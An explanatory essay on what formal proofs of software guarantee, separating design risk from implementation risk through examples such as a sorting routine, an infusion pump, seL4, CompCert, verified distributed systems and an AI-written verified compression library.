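# Design risk and implementation risk: what formal guarantees leave open in software and AI systems

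## What does a formal proof about a program establish?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program does what a written specification requires. Engineers apply it mostly to software whose failure would have serious consequences, such as compilers, cryptographic code and the core of an operating system. A specification states precisely, in mathematical terms, what a system must do and what it assumes about its surroundings. The implementation is the code, compiler output, libraries and hardware that make up the running system. A verified system can still cause harm in two ways. The specification may omit or misstate something people need, which is called design risk. Or the running system may differ from what the engineers verified, which is called implementation risk. A routine that sorts a list of numbers is enough to show what a proof establishes and where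 each risk comes from.

### A sorting routine

Suppose a programmer wants to put lists of numbers in increasing order and writes down, as the whole specification, "the output is in order". A proof needs something more exact than that. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-checked proof, builds the idea from three rules. The empty list is in order. Any list with one element is in order. A longer list is in order if its first element is no larger than its second, and the list from the second element onwards is in order. For a sorting function f, the specification then reads:

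for every list l, InOrder(f(l))

A program can meet this specification by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, as *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out. Given [3, 1, 2], it returns [ ]. The proof takes one step. For every l, f(l) is the empty list, which is in order by the first rule. A proof checker correctly accepts the proof, because the theorem is true.

The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, or in mathematical terms a permutation of it. The textbook's specification has both halves:

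for every list l, Permutation(l, f(l)) and InOrder(f(l))

With the permutation condition, a program that always returns the empty list fails on every input except the empty list. The specification must also require sorted output, because a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the permutation condition. The permutation condition must also account for repeated numbers. If it required only that the same numbers occur in both lists, a program could turn [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2] and pass, despite losing a 1. The definition in *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) rules this out by requiring every number to occur equally often in both lists.

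Insertion sort is one program that meets the full specification. It sorts everything after the first element, then inserts the first element in its place. On [3, 1, 2] it begins with an empty list, inserts 2 to get [2], inserts 1 to get [1, 2], and inserts 3 to get [1, 2, 3]. The proof follows the structure of the program. It first shows that inserting a number into an ordered list gives an ordered list that contains the same numbers plus the new one. The program sorts the empty list correctly. If it sorts every list of n elements correctly, it also sorts every list of n + 1 elements correctly, because it sorts n of them and inserts the remaining one. It therefore sorts lists of every length correctly. *Specifications in Practice*, a set of course notes, gives the full proof in the proof assistant Lean in under a hundred lines.

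Testing cannot establish that a sorting program works on lists of every length. There are about 10^96 different lists of ten 32-bit numbers alone, and a test suite tries perhaps a few thousand of them. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) distinguishes tests, runtime checks and proofs. Tests check a specification on finitely many inputs, runtime checks evaluate it each time the program runs and so catch a fault only after it has happened, and proofs cover all possible inputs. Edsger Dijkstra held that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that he allowed an exception in the same essay for functions with finitely many inputs, since a programmer can try them all. A laptop can try all 65,536 inputs to a function of two 8-bit numbers in well under a second, but it can't try every input to a sorting function, because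 lists can be any length.

### What a reader of the proof has to trust

People write proofs of this kind in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that checks every step. A small core, called the kernel, determines whether a proof is valid. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's kernel, explains that keeping it small allows other parts of the proof assistant, such as automation and editor support, to be large and complicated without anyone having to trust them, because the kernel still checks whatever they produce.

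*Type Checking in Lean 4* distinguishes a theorem about a program from the compiled program that runs on a computer. "Insertion sort is correct" is a statement about a mathematical function. Believing it requires trusting only the kernel, while believing that the compiled routine sorts correctly also requires trusting the compiler.

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found bugs in three systems with such proofs. They include in the trusted computing base the verification tools (the verifier, the compiler and the build system), the libraries, operating system and hardware underneath the program, and the specification itself. The specification has to be trusted because the proof checker's kernel only checks that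 the proof matches it.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves as specified. *What the Proofs Assume* lists what its developers leave unproved, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware, which must work as its makers describe. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or behave correctly. The line between code covered by a machine-checked proof and code trusted without one is called the verification boundary, and it can move. On some processors, for example, the developers no longer have to trust the compiler because an automatic tool verifies its output. They also assume that the axioms of their logic are consistent and that the proof assistant checked this particular proof correctly. They advise readers who are concerned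 about these assumptions to consider the hardware and the assembly code first.

### The guarantee in symbols

Let I stand for the implementation and S for the behaviour that the specification demands. Let A stand for the environment assumptions, the conditions on the network, hardware, users or physical world that the proof takes as given. A proof then establishes:

A ⇒ (I satisfies S)

If the assumptions hold, the implementation does what the specification demands.

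Even insertion sort relies on an assumption, because the textbook's insert function requires the list it receives to be in order. Inserting 2 into [3, 1] gives [2, 3, 1], which is unsorted, but the fault lies with whoever supplied the list. Within the sorting routine, a proof can remove this assumption, since every list that reaches insert has just come out of the sorting function, but no proof can remove the assumption that the memory chip returns the numbers the program stored in it.

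A badly chosen assumption can also make a theorem trivial. If A includes "the input is already in order", a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the full specification. The theorem remains true when someone runs the program on an unsorted list, but it guarantees nothing about the output.

Getting from this conditional to real safety takes two further claims:

- A is true of the world in which the system runs.
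- S is enough for safety: a system that behaves as S demands, in that world, does no unacceptable harm.

Suppose a hospital uses the verified sorting routine to order its waiting list by urgency score. The sickest patients come first if 1 marks the most urgent cases, but the same program puts them last if the most urgent cases are scored 5. Every theorem about the program holds either way, because the specification does not cover what the scores mean. The specification also sets no time limit, and the textbook chapter states explicitly that it proves nothing about efficiency. A program that tried one ordering after another until it found the right one would meet the specification, even though twenty patients can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways.

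Requirements engineers, who work out what a system is for, have a framework for facts like the direction of the urgency scale. It defines requirements, specifications and domain knowledge, and how they relate. In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave describes developing it with Michael Jackson in the 1990s. *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter et al., 2000) presents a condensed version. In the framework's terms, "sickest first" is the requirement, "increasing order" is part of the specification, and the meaning of a score of 1 is domain knowledge. The specification implies the requirement only when combined with that domain knowledge.

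Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued that formal methods could not help to prove the two further claims. Every program relies on a model, a simplified description of its subject. Software that doses drugs, for example, might treat absorption as proportional to body weight. A correctness proof shows only that the program is correct relative to the model, not that the model fits the patient. Smith wrote that there was no theory at all of the relationship between a model and the world, and therefore thought "verification" was the wrong name for the technique. The seL4 developers concede that some assumptions about the physical world always remain and need checking by other means. Smith saw this mainly as a limit, but they see a gain in listing the assumptions explicitly, because reviewers can then inspect a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. Both views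 seem right, and the size of the gain depends on how hard those items are to check. It is easier to check 340 lines of assembly code, which reviewers can read, than an assumption about a patient's metabolism.

### Verification and validation

Engineers have separate words for the two kinds of checking. Verification compares the implementation with the specification, and validation checks whether the specification captures what people need. According to NASA's software handbook, *SWE-055*, validation confirms that "the right system is being produced", and verification that the product "is being produced correctly". The empty-list program passes verification against the one-line specification, but during validation someone should notice that the specification doesn't capture what people need.

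Validation never ends in a theorem, because it compares a specification with an informal requirement in somebody's head. Software Foundations quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." Lahiri makes the same point about automation, that only the user can finally say whether a specification is right. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Its strictest procedure builds a suspect proof in an isolated environment and replays it through Lean's kernel or an independently written checker, or both. Even then, it lists human error in the theorem's statement among the things that could be wrong.

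So people build confidence by other methods. NASA's handbook suggests prototypes, formal reviews and going through test cases with the people who will use the system. The textbook chapter recommends writing the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent. For example, "in order" can mean that each element is no larger than the next, or that for any two positions the earlier element is no larger than the later one, and a short proof shows that these are equivalent. This method is good for catching a slip in a formula, but it would not have caught the missing permutation condition, because both versions describe only the order of the output and not its relation to the input.

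One ordinary test would have exposed the gap in the specification. Given [3, 1, 2], the empty-list program returns [ ], but the tester expects [1, 2, 3]. The tester knows what sorting is, so the test brings in knowledge that the specification left out. The seL4 developers test code they have already proved for much this reason, and call it "testing the specification".

Even careful readers can miss gaps in a specification. Lahiri describes one written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for a function that finds the elements two arrays have in common. It required every item in the result to occur in both arrays, and no item to occur twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it whatever the arrays contain. An automated check found the gap by substituting wrong outputs and testing whether the specification excluded them. Replacing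 an "if" with an "if and only if" fixed it. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it excludes no correct program, and complete if it excludes the incorrect ones. For a sorting function, a specification that requires only that the output be in order is sound but far from complete.

### Four levels, three gaps

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) makes a finer division, with four levels from top to bottom. Properties are the things that should always be true or never be true. The specification describes what the system does, the implementation does it, and reality is the level people actually care about. Hatfield-Dodds regards the gap between each level and the next as a substantial difficulty for every kind of formal method. The talk goes on to dispute several hopes for verifying AI systems.

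In the hospital, one property would be that no patient ever drops off the waiting list. A specification that requires only that the output be in order leaves a gap between properties and specification, because a sorted list can still be missing patients. Requiring the output to be a permutation of the input closes that gap for this property. A proof addresses the next gap, between specification and implementation, and closes it to the extent that the trusted computing base is sound. A gap remains between implementation and reality. For instance, if a nurse types 4 instead of 1, the routine sorts the list correctly but uses the wrong number.

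Hatfield-Dodds uses "specification" a little more narrowly than the definition above, to mean a description of the system's behaviour, and would call "the output is in order" a property. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing library that checks an implementation directly against properties, without needing a specification in this narrower sense. The programmer writes a property, and the library generates random inputs and looks for one that breaks it. If the programmer supplies both conditions on sorting, Hypothesis will catch the empty-list program almost at once, but with only the first condition it will never find a fault.

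## How is design risk told apart from implementation risk?

Design risk comes from a wrong or incomplete specification, and implementation risk comes from a running system that departs from the specification or design that engineers verified. Engineers can tell which one caused a failure by what they have to change before a proof can rule out a repeat. If they have to state a different theorem, with a new requirement or assumption, the failure came from the design. If they can keep the theorem and repair part of the system or its tools, such as the code, compiler, hardware or proof checker, the failure came from the implementation.

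The rule depends on whether the failure could recur, because a patch to the program can hide a fault in the specification. Smith describes a program that must factor a number C into A and B, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, and its proof of correctness is valid. A programmer could rewrite it to return 2 and 7 without changing the specification, but a later version could return 1 and 14 again and still be proved correct. Preventing this requires a specification that forbids 1 as a factor. Even then, a program could return −1 and −14, so the specification needs another change.

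### An infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein at a set rate. Imagine one whose makers have proved that it never delivers more than 10 millilitres an hour. The software reads a flow sensor and stops the motor when the reading reaches 10. The theorem has an assumption and a demand:

if the sensor always reports the current flow, then at every time t, flow(t) ≤ 10

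Now suppose that 10 millilitres an hour is safe for adults, and a nurse connects the pump to a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The pump delivers 9 millilitres an hour, as the theorem allows, and the child gets an overdose. To prevent a repeat, the makers need a new requirement in the theorem, perhaps that the hourly flow in millilitres never exceeds 10 or 0.15 times the patient's weight in kilograms, whichever is lower. That would limit this child to 1.8 millilitres an hour. This is a design failure because the theorem had to change. A pump that never starts is also a design failure, because it satisfies the theorem but leaves the patient without the drug.

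A compiler error is a different case. The source code compares each reading with the limit, but the compiler wrongly removes the comparison as unnecessary, and the pump delivers 14. The makers repair the compiler and rebuild the software. This is an implementation failure because the repair changes neither the theorem's limit of 10 nor its assumption about the sensor. If the makers also proved that the machine code respects the limit, the proof would cover a different object, but the requirement and the assumption would be the same, so the failure would still be one of implementation.

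A proof checker can also have a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Suppose the pump's code skips the limit check when a nurse restarts it after a pause, and the proof for that case contains an invalid step that the checker accepts. Once the makers repair the checker, it rejects the proof, and they find and fix the error in the code. This too is an implementation failure, because the theorem was the right one to prove but wasn't true of the original code.

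A pump whose safety proof is invalid may still be safe, since the theorem may be true anyway. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, collects anecdotes suggesting that mathematicians publish many more flawed proofs of true theorems than proofs of false ones. In one, Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, remarked that most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Software with a flawed proof is probably less likely to be correct, because mathematicians mostly try to prove things they already have good reason to believe, while new code usually contains a mistake.

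The hardest case to classify is a sensor that reports old readings. Suppose each reading is two seconds old, and the flow has reached 11 while the software still reads 9. The theorem is still true, because it guarantees nothing when its assumption fails. One engineer calls this a design failure, because a specification includes its assumptions and this one was false for the pump's sensor. Her repair is a new theorem that assumes only that readings are at most two seconds old. If the flow can rise by no more than 1 millilitre an hour each second, the software must stop the motor when a reading reaches 8, because the true flow may by then be 10. Her colleague calls it an implementation failure, because the data sheet specifies current readings and this sensor is broken. A working sensor would make the pump safe without any change to the theorem.

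Of the two engineers' repairs, hers makes more sense if every sensor of that model lags, and his if a single unit has failed. The same disagreement arises over real software. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* includes a protocol whose proof assumed that the network never duplicates packets. It is clearer to count false assumptions separately than to force them into design risk or implementation risk.

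Smith recounts three false alarms in American missile-warning systems that divide in the same way. On October 5, 1960, the station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. The design did not account for echoes from the moon, so a specification would have had to mention them to prevent a repeat. In another incident, a faulty chip put random digits into the count of incoming missiles, and the remedy was to replace the chip. In a third, an operator mounted a training tape of a simulated attack on a spare computer, which went into service automatically when the main one failed. The software behaved correctly under the assumption that its input came from live radar. Engineers could make that assumption true by keeping training tapes off spare machines, or drop it and have the software check where its data came from.

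### A bound on the probability of harm

Call the pump's specification adequate if keeping to it is enough for safety whenever its assumptions hold. Unacceptable harm can then occur only if the specification is inadequate, an assumption is false, or the running pump departs from the specification. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. So:

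P(harm) ≤ P(specification inadequate) + P(an assumption is false) + P(system departs from specification)

The bound holds even if the events are not independent, as when a hurried team gets both the dose limit and the sensor wrong. It can be far higher than the actual probability of harm, since a limit that is wrong for children harms nobody on a ward with no children. The probabilities also differ in kind. Engineers can estimate how often sensors fail by counting failures, but a dose limit is either adequate or not, so a probability that it is inadequate measures how unsure people are.

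A proof directly reduces only the probability that the system departs from its specification, and not to zero, because the compiler, the hardware or the proof checker may be faulty. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the dose limit in the specification is wrong, even a perfect proof can't bring the bound on total risk below that. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, therefore has a human check the question while the verifier checks the answer.

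Gwern quotes a story by the mathematician Richard Hamming that shows how uncomfortable this division can be. A physicist asked Hamming to check a calculation of the probability that a test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic apparently correct but could not vouch for the formulas describing how oxygen and nitrogen would react, because no experiment had reached the necessary energies. The physicist replied that he wanted Hamming to check only the arithmetic, but correct arithmetic could not remove the uncertainty about the formulas.

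Working on a proof can still reduce the other probabilities indirectly. Smith observes that trying to prove a program correct often reveals confusions that the finished proof would not. An engineer who has to write down "the sensor always reports the current flow" may well stop to ask how old the readings are.

A proof can also make people careless. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove the safeguards that would have limited the damage. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers expected every program to be verified and so made no special provision for handling run-time errors. If the makers of the pump removed a mechanical flow limiter because they had verified the software, they could easily raise the probability of harm,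 since the limiter would have protected patients from both stale sensor readings and a broken compiler.

The way engineers write the specification also moves risk from one part of the bound to another. If the specification allowed the pump to do anything, the pump could never depart from it, but the specification would be useless for safety. The version that tolerates readings two seconds old makes a false assumption less likely, but it also makes the proof harder and the pump stop sooner. A low probability of departure therefore means little unless one also knows what the specification requires and assumes.

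### One engineer's implementation is another's specification

Doctors want the pump not to overdose anyone. A pharmacist turns that wish into a limit of 10 millilitres an hour, a programmer turns the limit into source code, and a compiler turns the source code into instructions for a processor. The limit implements the doctors' wish and is the programmer's specification. The source code implements the limit and is the specification that the compiler's output has to meet.

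The same defect can therefore be a design failure for one team and an implementation failure for another. Suppose the compiler's developers have verified it against a formal description of the programming language, and the description contains a wrong rule for numbers too large to fit in memory. The compiler follows the rule, and the pump miscalculates a dose. This is an implementation failure for the pump's makers, who can keep their theorem and wait for a corrected compiler, but a design failure for the compiler's developers, because they have to correct the description and prove a new theorem. Anyone who applies the repair rule needs to say which theorem they mean.

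The highest written specification can be checked only against people's intentions, which may conflict, because there is no higher specification to prove it against. Smith imagines a chain that starts with a public that wants peace. The President takes this to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician writes a program to distinguish a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. Smith asks whose intention the program has to satisfy to be correct. The program could meet the technician's own specification exactly and still do nothing for peace.

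### Can a proof apply to a physical machine?

From 1979 until the end of the 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers argued over whether a proof could establish anything about a running machine. De Millo and colleagues doubted that anyone would have good reason to believe a proof that a program is correct. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, rework it and use the result. Even this process can take years to expose an error. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Proofs about programs, De Millo and colleagues argued, never go through this process because they are too long and dull for anyone to read.

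Maurer (1979), in a letter published in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, answered that nobody reads a compiler's output either, yet programmers trust compilers and could come to trust a verifier in the same way. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, added that a verifier is a single program, so if many people rely on it, checking it is worth a great deal of human effort. This seems a good answer, because a proof assistant's kernel is small and thousands of users depend on it, so it gets the kind of scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues thought necessary. Their argument is stronger when applied to specifications, which people still have to read and judge.

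De Millo and colleagues also predicted that nobody would ever verify a system large enough to do a real task, but the verification of the seL4 kernel has since proved them wrong. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that in 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. De Millo and colleagues had imagined 20,000 lines of proof for a 300-line program, which is nearly three times that ratio. They were more accurate about cost. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, and Kleppmann thinks that for most systems bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, though he expects AI to change this. In 1979, Maurer had offered to verify a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000, but admitted that this was not cost-effective.

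They also complained that a programmer who sees the word "VERIFIED" does not know the limits within which the program will work. Maurer replied that the theorem states those limits as conditions on the input, and that a program can test its input against them before it starts. The pump's software can test only some of these conditions. It can check that the weight entered is between 1 and 200 kilograms, but it can't tell from a reading alone whether the sensor is two seconds behind.

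Maurer also accepted that no proof can validate a specification. He expected the bugs left in verified programs to be specification errors, such as a program sending a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't rule that out. Richard Hill, in a letter in the same collection, thought specification errors were much more serious than implementation errors. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations in which 60 percent of maintenance work went on enhancements, documentation and efficiency, and only 17 percent on emergency fixes and routine debugging. These figures give only a rough comparison of the two kinds of error, because a customer who asks for a new feature has not necessarily found a mistake in the old specification.

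In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that proof is the wrong kind of evidence for how a program will perform. He reasoned that deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical system. People can learn how a physical system behaves only by observing it, and observation never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that a program's performance cannot be guaranteed, even in theory.

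Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists (1989) objected in *Editorial Process Verification* that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, since researchers in the field did not claim to offer an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had claimed just that. Hoare had written in 1969 that reasoning from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". When Barwise (1989) quoted the sentence without those four words in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to restore them. They make Hoare's claim conditional, like the theorem about the pump. Barwise answered that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer's objection succeeds if it means the surroundings, but if it means the description,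 Hoare's claim holds and a proof is useful to the extent that the description is accurate.

The straw-man charge was not entirely fair, because McCarthy, in his reply to the critics, said the goal of verification was to eliminate testing programs on individual cases. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) considers Fetzer's argument valid only against people who think proof makes testing unnecessary. He lists what the seL4 developers still test, including code the proof assumes is correct, versions of the kernel it does not cover, and how fast the verified code runs.

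Fetzer was right that the probability of a departure can never be zero, but this does not show that a proof fails to reduce it. Other critics made this point by comparing programs with the rest of applied mathematics. Barwise reports a letter in which Bevier, M. K. Smith and Young argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that rejecting every such model would mean rejecting physics. Fetzer denied having called verification useless. He wrote that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance. This left the two sides little to disagree about except how often people in the field had encouraged that belief.

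Brian Cantwell Smith's objection from 1985 is harder to answer, because it concerns the world outside the computer. A proof about the Thule station would have relied on the designers' model of the sky, which left out the moon. Smith added that simulations could not have revealed the omission, since programmers build them from the same models. Barwise agreed that this was the more serious problem. Mathematical models of computers are unusually good because people build computers and understand them well. Models of users and surroundings are much worse, and Barwise thought many bugs in released programs came from situations nobody had anticipated.

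McCarthy proposed writing two specifications for any program that acts on the world. For a program that controls airport landings, the first would cover only what the program does with its inputs, such as clearing an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Engineers can prove from the program's text that it meets this specification. The second would require that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience, and the absence of nearby aircraft that don't use the system. Given a mathematical theory of these conditions, engineers could prove that a program meeting the first specification also meets the second. For the pump, the theory would have to cover nurses who type in the wrong weight.

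## Where are the bugs found in formally verified software?

People who test verified software find almost all of its bugs outside the code that has proofs. The bugs are in the unproved code around it, in the verification tools, and in incomplete specifications. The most detailed evidence comes from Fonseca and colleagues, who examined three verified distributed systems (programs that run on several computers and coordinate over a network). Tests of a verified compiler and a verified compression library had similar results.

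### Three distributed systems

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each keep copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service survives if one server fails. IronFleet and Verdi are designed to appear to clients as a single server that handles requests one at a time, a property called linearizability. Chapar is designed to provide a weaker property, causal consistency, which means that a client who can see the effect of an event can also see the event. The servers in each system stay in agreement by following a set of rules called a protocol, and such protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

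Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, worked out what each verified component assumed about the rest of the system, and tried to violate those assumptions. They built a tool that disturbs the network and file system in ways the operating system allows, such as duplicating packets or cutting short a write to disk. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it.

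The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, their term for the unproved code that connects a proved program to the operating system. Three were in verification tools and two were in specifications. They also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols and found none. The buggy components were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base.

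Most of the shim bugs came from misunderstandings of what an operating system or library does. Verdi's server treated the result of each read from a network connection as a client's whole request, but a read can return just part of one. The server crashed when decoding the fragment. It also crashed repeatedly during recovery if the last entry in its log file was incomplete.

Other shim bugs gave wrong results:

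- A client could smuggle extra commands into Verdi by putting a line break inside an argument.
- Verdi deleted its old saved state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data.
- If a recovering Verdi server couldn't open its saved state because of a temporary error, it carried on as if there were none.
- When Chapar tried to send a message too large for one packet, a library kept the first part and joined it to the next message, so servers stored data that no client had sent.

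Three more of Verdi's bugs affected servers that had fallen behind. If a server missed about 200 requests, the update it needed overflowed its buffer and crashed it. If it missed about 2,500, the update was too big for a packet, and the server trying to send it stopped answering clients. With those two bugs fixed, a server that had missed more than 500,000 requests could still crash the sender. The function that lists the missing entries calls itself once per entry and ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished calls. Rocq had generated this function from code proved correct, but the proof didn't cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues count the bug as part of the shim, although the code that crashed was on the proved side of the verification boundary.

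### A duplicated packet and a missing requirement

Chapar's servers send each other updates using UDP, a network protocol that can lose, duplicate or reorder packets. The algorithm they implement assumes a reliable network. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which this matters, with clients A, B and C connected to different servers:

1. A stores "NA" under the name "key", then replaces it with "Request".
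2. B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name "key-effect".
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to C's server.
4. C reads "Reply" under "key-effect", but "NA" under "key".

C can see the reply but not the request that caused it, which violates causal consistency. Before a server applies an update, it checks that it has already applied every update that this one depends on. An update the server has already applied still passes this check, so C's server applied "NA" a second time and overwrote "Request". Chapar's developers answered that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their proof assumes. They suggested several repairs, including replacing UDP to make the assumption true and modelling reordered packets in the proof to weaken the assumption.

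IronFleet's gap was in its specification. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so a server may receive the same request twice. If the request is to add 1 to a counter, most programmers expect the counter to go up by 1, not 2. IronFleet's code recognised repeated requests and handled them correctly, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the check for repeats, and the verifier accepted the result. They also wrote a machine-checked proof that the specifications allowed one request to take the counter to any value.

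The developers agreed that the specification did not cover repeated requests, but did not consider this a bug. In their view, linearizability doesn't guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once, and an application could filter out repeats. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues replied that if two groups of experts read a specification differently, it will lead to bugs in the programs that rely on it, which seems right whichever group has the better definition.

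The other specification bug was a mistake in one of Chapar's example clients. The client was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post about a photo could also see the photo. The check tested the post a second time instead of the photo, so it always succeeded.

The tool bugs were more alarming. IronFleet's build program ran the verifier on each file and read its output, but it stopped at the line that gave the number of errors and missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. The prover did crash, because IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. As a result, the build program would accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The part of the verifier that handles proofs was not at fault.

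Fonseca and colleagues are cautious about generalising. The three systems were research prototypes, 16 bugs is a small sample, and because they concentrated on source code and specifications, they may have missed bugs elsewhere in the trusted computing base. They also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra). The reports covered 555 bugs, of which 12 were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one protocol bug. They warn against comparing the verified and unverified totals, since the unverified systems are much larger, with many more features and far more users to report problems.

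The comparison of protocols is more informative, because finding no protocol bugs in eight months of deliberate searching is decent evidence that the proofs worked. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a proved component fails only if a programmer makes a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or verifier hides it. But protocol bugs were only about 2 percent of the 555. Storage and management tools accounted for 70 percent, and none of the three verified systems had proofs for anything as complicated as these.

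### A verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), CompCert guarantees that if it successfully compiles a program, and the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, the resulting assembly code behaves as the source code does.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. A compiler whose version printed a different answer from the rest was probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct answer, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and any dependence on 52 other kinds of behaviour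 that the C standard leaves to the compiler.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing and more than 325 reported bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two open-source compilers tested most. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. Fonseca and colleagues attribute 11 of the bugs to CompCert.

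All six of the CompCert bugs that silently produced wrong code were in its front end, the unproved part that translates C into the form where the proof begins. One affected a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a truth value, which in C is either 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled code evaluated it as false because CompCert treated the numbers as unsigned, which turned −1 into a huge positive number. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover conversions of this kind.

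Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit offset field only holds values from −32,768 to 32,767. The description omitted this limit because the developers expected the assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, to reject values outside the range. It did, so the bugs caused no harm. The remaining bugs made the compiler crash.

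Csmith found no errors in CompCert's proved optimisation passes, although many of the bugs it found in other compilers were in their optimisation passes. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler for which Csmith could not find wrong code. This is strong evidence, but it covers only the programs Csmith could generate, which at that time had no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

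The pattern has held since. Later Csmith runs did find missing cases that stopped the compiler with an internal error after it gained a longer integer type, according to a reply, evidently from a CompCert developer, on Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify*. Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the bugs found in CompCert and two offshoots, and none was in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unproved code expands and prints the assembly instructions. One offshoot, for example, output the instruction "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result. In CompCert itself, a mistake in the code for copying blocks of memory produced wrong programs on four types of processor, with no warning.

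They also found a more worrying kind of mistake. A processor keeps the values it is working on in registers, and the formal description of each instruction lists the registers it may overwrite. On three types of processor, some lists were incomplete. This apparently did no damage, because CompCert never kept anything important in the registers missing from the lists. But a developer could have added an optimisation that kept important values there, proved it correct, and still ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code.

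Rocq itself has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think these bugs are unlikely to matter for CompCert, since a developer would have to trigger one by accident, fail to notice, and accept a faulty optimisation as a result. They consider testing the printing code more urgent than removing the remaining need to trust the proof assistant, and the bugs found so far support this view.

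Engineers can avoid some of the unproved code. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes control software for nuclear plants that uses CompCert and strictly avoids its unproved extensions. Engineers cannot avoid the unproved code that prints assembly, because every compilation needs it.

### A compression library written by AI agents

In 2026, ten AI agents working autonomously wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. In April, Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, described an attempt to break it. One of its main theorems concerns compressing data and then decompressing it. For every sequence of bytes d shorter than 2^30 bytes (about a gigabyte) and every compression level k:

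decompress(compress(d, k)) = d

This guarantees that compressing a file within the limit and decompressing it with the same library loses no data. Taken alone, it doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller, so a program that returned its input unchanged both times would satisfy it. It also covers only data that the library itself compressed, so it doesn't guarantee what will happen with a damaged or malicious file from a stranger. Other theorems in lean-zip cover parts of the compression format, but none covers the code that opens ZIP archives and reads the sizes of the files inside.

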